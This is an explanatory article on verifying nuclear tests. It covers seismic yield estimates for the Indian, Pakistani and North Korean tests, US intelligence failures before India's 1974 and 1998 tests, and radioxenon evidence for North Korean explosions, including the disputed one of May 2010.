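
The American earthquake catalogue gave the explosion an mb of 5.2, which corresponds to only 38 kilotons even with Nevada's constants. For a yield of 55 kilotons, the constant *a* would have to be about 3.8, lower than in Nevada. Bowers and Selby's mb of 5.0 widens the gap.

Scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India's main nuclear weapons laboratory, replied that Pokhran's geology was different from that of other test sites. This is a fair objection to using a formula derived from other sites, but it would reconcile the official yield with the seismic data only if Pokhran transmitted P-waves even less well than Nevada does. That would be surprising, because Pokhran lies on old, stable crust.

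BARC also argued that signals from the two large devices had overlapped. The devices were in separate shafts, so in some directions their P-waves might have arrived out of step and partly cancelled each other. *Seismic analysis of Indian nuclear test*, a paper defending the official yield, describes how Indian scientists selected magnitudes from directions in which the waves should have reinforced each other. In *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, Douglas (2001) considered the assumption about interference unjustified.

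A rough calculation supports Douglas. P-waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downwards, so they sweep across the site at about 15 kilometres per second. If the shafts were one kilometre apart, one device's waves would be at most 0.07 seconds behind the other's. For two equal waves with a period of one second, this delay multiplies the combined amplitude by

cos(π × 0.07) ≈ 0.98

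which lowers the magnitude by about 0.01. To reach 55 kilotons from an mb of 5.2, India needs a reduction more than ten times as large, even with Nevada's constants.

The BARC Newsletter (1998) cited surface waves as further support. It averaged several surface-wave magnitudes (Ms) to get 3.62 and used the formula Ms = 2.14 + 0.84 × log₁₀(Y), which gives a yield of 58 kilotons. BARC called this a "perfect match" with its own figure. However, the American values in that average ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, which correspond to 32 and 95 kilotons. Slipping rock also distorted this test's surface waves, so Ms is a poor guide to its yield.

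The Indian scientists also cited radioactive samples from the test site. Such samples are in principle the best evidence, because radiochemistry can measure a yield to within about 10 percent. But foreign laboratories have had no samples, so they have been unable to check the result this way.

### Santhanam's dissent

K. Santhanam was in the core group behind the tests as an official of India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). In August 2009 he told a meeting on the CTBT that the thermonuclear device had been a "fizzle", according to Mainstream Weekly. The magazine Open reported that he put its yield at no more than 60 percent of the official figure, which it gave as 45 kilotons. That would be 27 kilotons at most. Parthasarathi and Santhanam (2009), in *Pokhran-II Thermo-Nuclear Test*, went further and wrote that the fusion stage had "actually failed".

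*Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, an article in The Hindu, describes an official meeting at which DRDO and BARC could not agree on the yield. The national security adviser took a voice vote of those present, including the armed service chiefs, and concluded that the government would stand by BARC. A vote was a poor way to settle a technical question, but this does not show which side was right.

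Santhanam's role in the tests gives his statement weight, but he said he relied on seismic measurements and the opinions of experts around the world, so his view is not fully independent of the foreign estimates. If the device failed, it was not the first. Jeffrey Lewis wrote on Arms Control Wonk (2009) that China's second thermonuclear device had produced an estimated 15 to 25 kilotons, and that the Livermore laboratory's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb had also failed.

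Santhanam's upper limit for the thermonuclear device and the official 12 kilotons for the fission bomb add up to 39 kilotons, close to the yield calculated with Nevada's constants but well above the estimates by Wallace and the American laboratories. The seismic evidence makes a total of 55 kilotons unlikely, and a fusion stage that performed badly would explain the shortfall. Even an accurate total would not show how much energy came from each device.

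### The missing signals of 13 May and Pakistan's tests

Wallace found no seismic sign of the two sub-kiloton tests that India said it conducted on 13 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. An explanation in Physics World was that the devices had exploded in a sand dune, which muffled the seismic waves.

The sand would have had to muffle the explosions a great deal. A half-kiloton explosion should have an mb of about 4.2 with the Semipalatinsk constants and 3.7 with Nevada's. If any signal on 13 May was at least 500 times smaller than that of an mb 5.0 explosion, its mb was no more than 2.3. The sand must then have weakened the waves by a factor of about 80 with the Semipalatinsk constants, or 24 with Nevada's. For comparison, the Office of Technology Assessment used a factor of 70 for an explosion in a large underground cavity built to hide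 it.

The yields may have been far below half a kiloton. *Physics World* reported that India had exploded three weapons, not five, but without a signal, seismologists cannot tell a very small explosion from none. India's claim of "less than a kiloton" also gives no minimum yield to check against seismic data.

Pakistan announced tests on 28 and 30 May. According to the Tucson Weekly, the declared yields were 40 to 45 kilotons for the largest device on the first day and 15 to 18 kilotons on the second. Wallace put the total yields at 9 to 12 kilotons for the first day and 4 to 6 for the second. Bowers and Selby's mb of 4.9 for the first day corresponds to 4 kilotons with the Semipalatinsk constants and 16 with Nevada's. A yield of 40 kilotons would require the constant *a* to be only 3.6. The seismic case against Pakistan's figure is therefore stronger than the case against India's.

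The number of Pakistani devices is harder to check. Pakistan's account of the first day varied between two, three and five devices, while a seismic network in Kyrgyzstan recorded one explosion, according to UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*. Several devices fired together at nearly the same place can look like one explosion to distant stations, so seismologists could estimate the total yield but not the number of devices.

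### North Korea's hydrogen-bomb claims

North Korea announced its first hydrogen-bomb test on 6 January 2016. The explosion had an mb of about 5.1, which gives a yield of 7 kilotons with the Semipalatinsk constants and 29 kilotons with the Nevada constants. South Korean intelligence estimated about 6 kilotons. These are low yields for a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

A low yield does not disprove North Korea's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 2016, because the second stage may have failed, as may have happened in India. The device could also have been a boosted fission bomb, in which a small amount of fusion fuel releases neutrons that make the fission more efficient. Calling such a device a hydrogen bomb would be misleading but not entirely baseless. If the device was a full two-stage weapon, the seismic data show that it did not produce the large yield that states usually want from one.

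The test of 3 September 2017 was much larger. North Korean state media described a "two-stage thermonuclear weapon", according to CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test*, and had just published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting a peanut-shaped device. North Korea also claimed it could adjust the yield from tens to hundreds of kilotons, as 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) noted.

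Official estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 test ranged from 50 kilotons in South Korea to 160 in Japan, according to The Day's *North Korea nuclear test maybe have been twice as strong*. A group at the University of Science and Technology of China calculated 108 kilotons, give or take 48, in a statement reproduced in Intel Today's *Two Years Ago — NORTH KOREA H-Bomb* (2019). A team of seismologists led from UC Santa Cruz (2019) estimated about 250 kilotons after accounting for the site's geology. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* places their result at the high end of the range.

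Much of this spread comes from differences in the measured magnitude. The US Geological Survey gave 6.3, while a study described by the Seismological Society of America (2018) gave an mb of 6.1. With the Semipalatinsk constants, those magnitudes correspond to about 290 and 160 kilotons. South Korea's agency measured a much lower magnitude and estimated 50 kilotons, which corresponds to an mb of 5.7. The yield estimates also differ because outsiders have to infer the depth of the device and the rock around it from maps and satellite images.

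Even the highest of these yields does not prove that the bomb had two stages. The Soviet Union's layered bomb of 1953 produced 400 kilotons with a single stage, and in 1952 the United States exploded a 500-kiloton bomb that used fission alone. But reaching 250 kilotons by fission alone takes a lot of fissile material. If 22 kilotons requires the fission of 1.2 kilograms of uranium, 250 kilotons requires nearly 14 kilograms, and the bomb must contain much more because a large part of it never splits. A state with a small stock of plutonium and enriched uranium would use less of it by using fusion to reach such a yield.

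The yield and the photographs make it likely that fusion supplied much of the energy in the 2017 test. They do not show what fraction fusion supplied, or whether the device in the photographs was the one that exploded. A seismometer cannot measure a bomb's weight, so the test did not establish whether the weapon would fit on a missile.

SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, explained soon after the test that radioactive debris can show whether fusion added to a bomb's yield. But nearly all of the debris at North Korea's test site stayed underground.

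## Why did India's tests in 1974 and 1998 come without warning?

American intelligence failed to warn of India's tests in 1974 and 1998 mainly because few people were examining the evidence, and most of them expected India not to test. In 1998 India also hid its preparations well. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, calls the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar".

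Seismic stations recorded both India's explosion of 18 May 1974 and its larger one of 11 May 1998, but seismometers detect a test only after it happens. Warning has to come from satellite photographs of shafts, cables and trucks, from agents and intercepted messages, or from what politicians say.

Confirmation of a test can be slow to reach the people who need it. India's Press Information Bureau put the first 1998 tests at 15:45 local time, or 6:15 a.m. in Washington. Seismic waves cross the whole earth in about 20 minutes, but that afternoon in Washington, the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, still had no independent confirmation, according to Pike's *A Major Intelligence Failure* (1998).

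### Even odds and unexamined photographs

The United States knew long before 1974 that India could build a bomb. A CIA article of December 1965 judged that India's facilities would let it start a weapons programme "at any time". An intelligence estimate two months earlier had suggested that India might describe an underground test as peaceful, as it did in 1974. The United States found it much harder to tell whether Indian leaders would decide to test.

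In late 1971 and early 1972, secret sources reported that an Indian test was near. The State Department's intelligence bureau reviewed the reports and warned on 14 January 1972 that the United States was giving the subject only modest priority, and that if India tried to hide its preparations, it "may well succeed". In February the bureau judged that India was unlikely to decide on a test within the next few months, partly because a test would put foreign aid at risk. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes the January paper and many later ones.

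Foreign officials disagreed about whether India would test. Canada had supplied the reactor that made India's plutonium, and the head of the Canadian atomic energy agency saw "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran India's Atomic Energy Commission. A Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, said in June 1972 that India had decided to test in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but American officials discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official position.

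That August the intelligence agencies estimated that India could produce a device within "a few days to a year" of deciding to, and put the chances of such a decision at "roughly even". The official post-mortem of July 1974 criticised this estimate for waffling and argued that the evidence had supported odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a test.

Raising the estimate by ten percentage points would have made little difference by itself. The estimated chance that India would decide to test was already even, and India might carry out that decision within days, which was a good reason to watch the desert closely. But the agencies' reporting on the subject fell off from October 1972. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme, thinks that Gandhi had approved final preparations the month before.

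The agencies also neglected new leads. In the spring of 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, suspected a coming test because Indian officials were keeping him away from important people and laboratories. When he got into the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre a month later, he noticed that the experimental staff were absent. The American consul in Bombay reported Pinajian's suspicions to Washington, and the secretary of state asked for more information, but the post-mortem listed the report among the evidence that analysts should have considered. In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi judged that India's economic problems had made an early test less likely than in previous years.

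*An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), the Intelligence Community Staff's post-mortem, blamed low priority and poor communication. Analysts seem to have assumed that someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. They had requested satellite photographs, apparently of the Thar Desert, but never asked the government's photographic interpreters to examine them. Censors removed the discussion of what the photographs showed, so it is unclear whether a closer look would have revealed the preparations.

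The low priority began with senior officials. In July 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a study of what an Indian test would mean for the United States. The agencies finished it by 1 September, but it then sat on his desk. The post-mortem recommended giving nuclear proliferation a much higher priority. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976), another internal review, found that those recommendations had had little impact.

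### The protest of December 1995

In 1995 American satellites did photograph signs of a coming test at Pokhran, the site India had used in 1974. Burr (2013) published e-mails in which American arms-control officials discussed the pictures, which one e-mail called "clear as mud". Analysts puzzled over trucks, people and what looked like cables for measuring an explosion. The cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

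The Clinton administration protested without waiting for certainty. In mid-December Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and the *New York Times* published the story on 15 December. No test followed. In January a State Department analyst concluded that it would be typical of Rao to let his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

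Burr thinks this is what happened, and that Rao would never have gone through with a test. But David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the 1998 failure, thought American pressure had probably averted one. If Burr is right, the protest achieved little and did some harm, because it gave India an idea of what the satellites could see and what the analysts looked for. Richelson suggests that the episode also misled the analysts by helping to convince them in 1998 that India would again stop short of testing.

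### Seven weeks in 1998

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) fought the early 1998 election on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998).

The BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had also hinted privately at a test. He had authorised preparations for one during his first term as prime minister in 1996, which lasted less than two weeks. A few months later he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that he and his party would favour a test.

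Vajpayee returned to office in March 1998, and India tested about seven weeks later, on 11 May. A CIA paper of 13 April had suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. When American officials raised the subject, Indian leaders said they were reviewing the country's whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. Some of these leaders may not have known about the plans, which the government shared with only a few people.

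The CIA's director, George Tenet, said in his press statement of 2 June 1998, "We did not get it right. Period." Jeremiah's report for him stayed secret, but the CIA (1998) published a transcript of the news conference at which Jeremiah described his findings.

Jeremiah's main criticism was that analysts and policymakers had expected Indian politicians to behave like American ones. They assumed the BJP would drop its promise once it faced the consequences of governing, and that no government would give up so many economic advantages for a test. Some people outside the agencies shared this belief. Best quotes a scholar who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had a different reason to doubt that India would test. They thought India's scientists knew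 their capability was inadequate and feared a failed test.

The agencies also had too few analysts. Only one regularly worked on the problem, and satellites took far more pictures than anyone examined. Burr writes that the photographs could have given early warning if analysts had studied them in time. Jeremiah was more cautious, because he had ten analysts review the evidence for about five days. Even knowing when and where India had tested, they found only signs that "something might be going on". Similar activity had continued at Pokhran for years, so an analyst would have had to notice that the activity in the last few days before the tests was unusual.

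Routine activity at a test site and low expectations of a test can together lead analysts to miss one coming, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose satellite photographs show trucks and digging at a site in half of all ordinary weeks and in 90 percent of the weeks just before a test. Seeing this activity multiplies the odds of a test by 1.8. An analyst who had put the chance at 1 percent would raise it only to 1.8 percent, while one who had put it at 20 percent would raise it to 31 percent, and only the second would have a strong reason to ask for more photographs.

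Repeated warnings lose their value in the same way. Pakistani politicians said they had told Washington that India was about to test. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about this, he replied that they had been doing so "since about 1974, I think".

Jeremiah divided the blame about equally between the agencies and India's success in keeping the secret. India had avoided the kinds of activity that it thought had revealed its test preparations in 1995. He doubted reports that it had also used missile preparations as a diversion. Concealment helps explain why the photographs were so unclear, but it doesn't explain why analysts thought a test was unlikely, since the BJP had published its nuclear policy.

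The same agencies did expect Pakistan's tests later that month. By then Pakistan had an obvious motive, and India had just shown that a government might accept sanctions in order to test.

### South Africa and North Korea

In August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that a Soviet satellite had found the site about a week earlier, and that the Americans seem to have had similar photographs. But a draft American reply, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), asked Moscow for the site's coordinates and size. Both accounts could be true if the Americans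 had the photographs but had not recognised the site in them.

Once the Americans knew where to look, they confirmed the discovery within days. By 13 August the State Department thought the site was probably for nuclear tests but could not tell whether one was imminent. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, recommended acting at once because waiting might make a test more likely. He proposed asking France, South Africa's main nuclear supplier, to join in requesting an inspection. South Africa denied that it was developing a weapon and promised there would be no nuclear explosive testing "of any kind".

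The Kalahari case was only a partial success for American intelligence. A 1978 interagency memorandum, the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, estimated that construction had begun in mid-1976, about a year before the discovery. It called the evidence ambiguous because the site had since acquired features unsuited to nuclear testing, and judged that South Africa had probably changed its plans after the site became public. If so, the protest may have prevented a test, but it also made it harder to prove that South Africa had intended one.

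South Africa may not have tried very hard to hide the site. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa* (1977) noted that security there was light and suggested that the South Africans might have wanted others to find it. If so, the discovery is poor evidence that satellites would catch a state determined to hide its preparations. The laboratory also warned against assuming that all aspiring nuclear states would respond to American pressure in the same way, a mistake much like the one Jeremiah identified in 1998.

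North Korea has sometimes announced its tests in advance. On 3 October 2006 it announced its first test, which it carried out six days later, and in January 2013 it announced another less than three weeks ahead. All six of its tests took place at Punggye-ri, so after the first one analysts knew where to look and could compare new photographs with old ones. Photographs were better at showing that the site was ready than when a test would happen. In December 2015 the website 38 North reported a new tunnel there but saw no sign of an imminent test. North Korea tested the following month without announcing it first.

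| Case | Location | Attention | Concealment | American expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | Desert region suggested, site not identified | Low | Small circle of decision-makers | Even odds in 1972, less likely by 1974 |
| South Africa, 1977 | Reported by Moscow | High after the report | Apparently light | Probable test site, timing unknown |
| India, 1995 | Known | High | Less than in 1998 | Test possible, decision uncertain |
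| India, 1998 | Known | Regular but not constant | Strong | No test soon |

The Americans knew about the Pokhran site in both 1995 and 1998, so knowing the location was not enough to predict the 1998 test. Between those years India improved its concealment and American attention declined, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much each change contributed to the surprise. For 1974, however, the documents give much more evidence of American neglect than of Indian deception.

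### Could a late decision leave nothing to see?

A government can prepare a test site long before it decides to test. If the shaft and the device are ready, the final order may come only days before the explosion, and satellite images cannot show a prime minister's decision. David Schneider, a State Department official, told British diplomats in September 1972 that India could test very quickly once it decided to. Rao's preparations in 1995 show that a site can look nearly ready without any decision to test.

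But preparing for a test takes much longer. In a Parliament of India (1998) debate about Pakistan's tests, one member argued that no country could prepare for a nuclear test within a fortnight. The late-decision argument is particularly weak for 1974, because if Perkovich's date is right, Gandhi approved final preparations 20 months before the explosion.

The argument is stronger for 1998, when the new government had only seven weeks and could build on years of earlier work. It explains why analysts might have missed the date, but not why they thought a test unlikely. They could have warned in April that India might test within weeks and that satellites might not reveal it beforehand. Even that warning might not have stopped the tests. Jeremiah told a reporter that, in his personal opinion, better intelligence could not have averted them.

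## How can an underground test be shown to be nuclear?

Radioactive xenon can show that an underground explosion was nuclear, if enough of the gas escapes and reaches a detector before it decays. Seismic waves alone are not enough, because a buried chemical explosion can produce the same waves. Xenon gave good evidence that the first and third of North Korea's six announced tests were nuclear. Nobody reported any xenon after the second test, and the findings after the other three are weaker. Radioactive traces also led Lars-Erik De Geer to conclude that North Korea had carried out a secret test in May 2010, but other specialists dispute his conclusion.

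### How xenon leaves the ground

Fission produces a lot of xenon, some immediately and some later, as radioactive iodine decays. Most other fission products condense or stick to rock, but xenon is unreactive and can escape. Monitoring stations measure four forms of it: xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, xenon-133m (2.2 days), xenon-133 (5.2 days) and xenon-131m (11.8 days). The "m" marks a nucleus in a long-lived excited state. Most of these half-lives are long enough for the gas to reach a station, and all are too short for it to build up in the atmosphere over the years.

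Heat from the explosion pushes gas upwards. Falling air pressure also draws gas up through the cracks, and some of it stays in the surrounding rock when the pressure rises again, so the gas climbs in steps, a process called barometric pumping. In *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared the two processes at the site of a 1989 American test, 600 metres below the Nevada desert. For ten days they pumped air and a tracer gas into the rubble left by the explosion, using only 10 to 20 percent of the driving force they would expect from the explosion's heat. The tracer reached the surface in less than two days, whereas their model predicted that barometric pumping alone would have taken months.

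Gas may rise more slowly through the granite at North Korea's site than through the volcanic rock at the Nevada site, which has deep vertical cracks. But the experiment shows that gas can escape within days from a test that seemed well sealed.

### Counting a few decays

Many stations use a Swedish instrument called SAUNA, which Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues (2009) describe in *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea*. It passes about 1.5 cubic metres of air an hour through activated charcoal, which traps xenon. After 12 hours the instrument removes water, carbon dioxide and radon, leaving about a millilitre of xenon, nearly all of it stable. The xenon goes into a hollow plastic cell inside a larger detector. A decaying xenon nucleus usually gives off an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray together. The plastic cell detects the electron, and the outer detector picks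 up the ray. Counting only simultaneous signals removes most of the background, and the energies of the electron and the ray identify the isotope.

In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer (2012) puts the detection limit at about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre for three of the xenon isotopes and about 0.9 for xenon-135, much of which decays during the seven hours of processing. A becquerel is one decay per second, so at the lower limit the xenon from 15 cubic metres of air produces only one decay every five or six minutes.

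### Bomb, reactor or medical plant?

Reactors also release xenon, but usually in different proportions, because the longer-lived isotopes build up in them. De Geer puts the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 activity at 0.3 to 0.5 for an ordinary power reactor. The ratio is far higher in fresh xenon from a bomb, but once the gas has separated from its parent iodine, the ratio halves about every ten hours and can fall to a reactor's level within days. Analysts then also need to measure the two excited forms of xenon, but a weak sample may contain too little of them.

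Plants that make medical isotopes are harder to exclude. They irradiate uranium only briefly and process it soon afterwards, so their xenon can be nearly as fresh as a bomb's. Earlier work cited in *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) found that such plants can produce xenon isotope ratios indistinguishable from an explosion's. Carrigan and colleagues add that bomb xenon can resemble a medical plant's in the first ten days if analysts ignore how the gas separates from iodine underground.

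Analysts can help identify the source of a detection by using a computer model and past weather data to trace the air backwards from the station. For every place and hour, the model calculates how much a release there would have been diluted before reaching the detector. Analysts then look for a place where one plausible release would explain all the measurements, including those that found nothing. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, repeated this with 51 slightly different versions of the weather to see which possible sources depended on small errors in the wind data. The method usually narrows the source only to a region, so it works best when seismic waves have already provided a time and place.

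### North Korea's first two tests

Two days after North Korea's test of 9 October 2006, the United States collected air samples that confirmed it, according to the official statement quoted by the Nautilus Institute. Ringbom and colleagues took a mobile sampler to South Korea, near the northern border, collected five samples between 11 and 14 October, and flew them to Stockholm. The highest xenon-133 concentration was 7.16 millibecquerels per cubic metre, compared with an average of 0.24 and a maximum of 0.9 in 82 samples from the same place that winter.

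A transport model suggested that one becquerel released at the test site would have added about 10⁻¹⁶ becquerels to each cubic metre of air at the sampler. The release was therefore roughly

0.007 / 10⁻¹⁶ = 7 × 10¹³ becquerels

A one-kiloton explosion produces about 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133, so a leak of 0.7 percent would explain the measurement. The isotope ratios were less useful. Two samples seemed to contain xenon-133m, but only slightly above the level at which chance produces a false detection in 5 percent of samples.

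The xenon also reached Yellowknife in northern Canada, then the nearest working xenon station in the CTBTO's network. A transport model predicted peaks there on 23 and 27 October. According to the CTBTO, the station recorded them on 21 and 25 October, two days earlier than predicted but with the same four-day interval.

The obvious alternative source of the xenon-133 at Yellowknife was Chalk River, a Canadian laboratory that made medical isotopes. Stocki, Ungar and colleagues (2011), in *North Korean nuclear test of October 9th, 2006*, had good reason to consider it, because their model had traced xenon at Yellowknife in March 2005 to the laboratory, more than 2,900 kilometres away. But the laboratory's releases in October 2006 were ordinary, and given the winds, the measurements fit a release from North Korea but not one from Chalk River. The xenon-133 at Yellowknife would have been weak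 evidence by itself, but together with the samples from South Korea it makes a strong case that the test was nuclear.

No station reported xenon after North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, although the explosion was about five times as large as the first. De Geer thinks this was unsurprising, since North Korea had learned from the first leak and seismic analysis suggested that the second device was much deeper, at about 550 metres instead of 200. It is unclear whether North Korea contained the xenon through skill or luck, according to DFAT's *Detection and Analysis of the DPRK Nuclear Test in February 2013*, an Australian government report.

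### Dating the xenon of April 2013

Stations in the region detected nothing significant for three weeks after North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. The agency runs the CTBTO's station at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, where three samples in a row contained both xenon-133 and xenon-131m on 8 and 9 April, 55 days after the test. The highest levels were 3.05 and 0.73 millibecquerels per cubic metre respectively, compared with normal upper limits of 0.64 and 0.21, according to Japan's national CTBT secretariat (2013). The station at Ussuriysk, in the Russian Far East, detected lower levels on 12 and 13 April.

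Analysts could date the fission from the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133, much as chemists had dated the Soviet debris in 1949. But this calculation also has to include iodine-131, which keeps producing xenon-131m for weeks. Suppose a plutonium bomb's xenon and iodine stay together in a sealed cavity. After the first week or so, De Geer's fission yields and half-lives give a ratio of activities of about

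R ≈ 0.0072 × (e^(0.0737t) − e^(0.0458t))

where t is in days. The number 0.0737 is the difference between the decay constants of the two xenon isotopes, and 0.0458 is the difference between those of xenon-133 and iodine-131. The ratio is 0.09 after 40 days, 0.22 after 50 and 0.33 after 55.

In the strongest Takasaki sample, JAEA measured a ratio of 0.21 ± 0.04. By the formula, the fission would have happened 47 to 52 days earlier, slightly too recently for the February test. But the xenon may have left its iodine behind. If it had done so by moving into a nearby tunnel three and a half weeks after the explosion, its ratio would have been about 0.21 on day 55. In simulations, Carrigan and colleagues similarly found that the Japanese samples fitted gas from a tunnel or other space near the surface, while the Russian samples, which had higher ratios, fitted gas from the explosion's own cavity.

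The CTBTO (2013) announced that the ratio of xenon isotopes was consistent with fission that had occurred more than 50 days earlier, but it was still checking whether a reactor could have been responsible. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* later judged North Korea's February test the likely source. It could explain all the detections only by assuming more than one release, and it could not determine whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium.

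In *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018) found two possible source regions for the xenon, one around the test site and one near the border between China and Mongolia. The second became less likely when they set the low readings, which could have come from civilian reactors, to zero. The xenon makes a nuclear explosion very likely, mainly because the isotopes, the date and the winds all agree with the seismic record.

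### Weaker evidence in 2016 and 2017

After North Korea's test of 6 January 2016, the Takasaki monitoring station in Japan detected raised xenon-133 in five consecutive samples from 16 to 19 February, but no other xenon isotope. The station had recorded more than 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre on six occasions in 2015, none of which De Meutter and colleagues could link to North Korea. A high xenon-133 reading there is therefore weak evidence of a test.

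De Meutter and colleagues found that no single civilian source releasing up to 10¹² becquerels a day could explain the February measurements, but a larger release from the test site could. That release would have been about 1.3 percent of the xenon-133 from a 10-kiloton explosion. The lack of xenon-131m is consistent with such a release, because the expected concentrations, at most 0.24 millibecquerels per cubic metre, were below the detection limit in every sample. However, the researchers could not exclude a leak close to the station, and with only one isotope they could not date the fission.

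No xenon detection after North Korea's September 2016 test was widely accepted. After the much larger test of September 2017, South Korea's nuclear safety commission reported traces of xenon-133 and attributed them to North Korea, but could not determine what kind of bomb had been tested. The size of the 2017 explosion was better evidence than the xenon that it was nuclear.

### A secret test in May 2010?

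In May 2010 four stations around North Korea detected fission products, although no government had reported an explosion. De Geer gives barium concentrations in millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre and xenon concentrations in thousandths.

| Station | First detection | Main isotopes | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | 13 May | Xenon-135, xenon-133 | 10.0 and 2.45 |
| Takasaki, Japan | 15 May | Xenon-133 | 1.49 |
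| Okinawa, Japan | 15 May | Barium-140, lanthanum-140 | 81.9 (barium) |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | 15 May | Lanthanum-140 | 12.2 (barium, inferred) |

The barium is the most remarkable finding because it forms from xenon-140, which has a half-life of only 13.6 seconds. The gas must therefore have escaped almost immediately. Yet the stations found no iodine-131 or tellurium-132, which reactor accidents normally release. De Geer concluded that rock or a filter had held back everything except the gases. The xenon at Geojin was also very fresh, with a ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 of about 4.

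The ratio of barium-140 to its decay product, lanthanum-140, dated the fission to between the start of 10 May and the start of 12 May. De Geer corrected for pairs of gamma rays that hit the Okinawa detector together and looked like one. Without that correction, the estimated date would have been up to three and a half days later.

Geojin had detected no xenon-133m, which De Geer could reconcile with his hypothesis only by assuming that older xenon-133 was already in the cavity. He proposed an earlier test in the same chamber in mid-April, partly because a North Korean newspaper reported on 12 May that scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April. Jeffrey Lewis, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), called this scenario "extraordinarily artificial".

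That objection became much weaker when one explosion turned out to be enough. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, explained the ratios without an April test by allowing for xenon separating from iodine. De Geer (2013), in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, also switched to a single explosion, in which molten rock trapped the iodine. Another doubt was whether the lanthanum detected at Ussuriysk had come from fission, since a reactor can make it from ordinary lanthanum. Three of the station's spectra, added together, show a barium peak of about 340 counts on a background of 5,800. The peak is 3 to 4.5 standard deviations above the background, depending on how well the background is known, and makes it likely that the Ussuriysk and Okinawa detections had the same source.

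The seismic evidence is much less clear. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards searched records from Mudanjiang, in north-eastern China, for five days from De Geer's scenarios. They compared the records with the waves from North Korea's known tests, because this method can find a weak signal of the same shape in noise. They found no match, and concluded that no explosion above about a ton had taken place near the test site on those days unless something had muffled it. De Geer had allowed for an explosion of up to 50 tons, or 200 tons in an enlarged cavity.

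In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a magnitude 1.4 event at the test site, recorded by a closer Chinese station about 105 kilometres away. They used the relative strength of its P-waves and S-waves to identify it as an explosion of about 3 tons. It occurred at 00:08:45 UTC on 12 May, nine minutes after the end of De Geer's interval, but that interval covered only one standard error, so the two are compatible. Zhang and Wen found no similar event in April or May. If such events happen about once every two months, the chance of one falling within a given two-day period is about 3 percent.

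The timing of North Korea's fusion announcement weakened another part of De Geer's case. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) noted that the announcement came more than seven hours before the event, so could not have reported it. The same article judged satellite images of the site inconclusive.

Sean Ford and William Walter of the Livermore laboratory then searched more distant stations. They found no signal, although a 3-ton explosion at the proposed place and depth should have produced one. The event could still have been an explosion if its yield was below about a ton or it happened several kilometres from the proposed place. A temporary station nearer the site recorded the event, but it also recorded a similar signal on 6 June, which might point to mining or construction.

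Kim, Richards, Schaff and colleagues found the event in records from another temporary network and published their analysis in 2017. The event's P/S ratio looked more like an earthquake's. They concluded that there was still no explosion to associate with the radioactive traces, though they said they had no rigorous proof that the event was an earthquake. At high frequencies, both groups' measurements fell between those of known explosions and those of earthquakes. Zhang and Wen have kept their view, and in 2023 they placed the event near a tunnel entrance.

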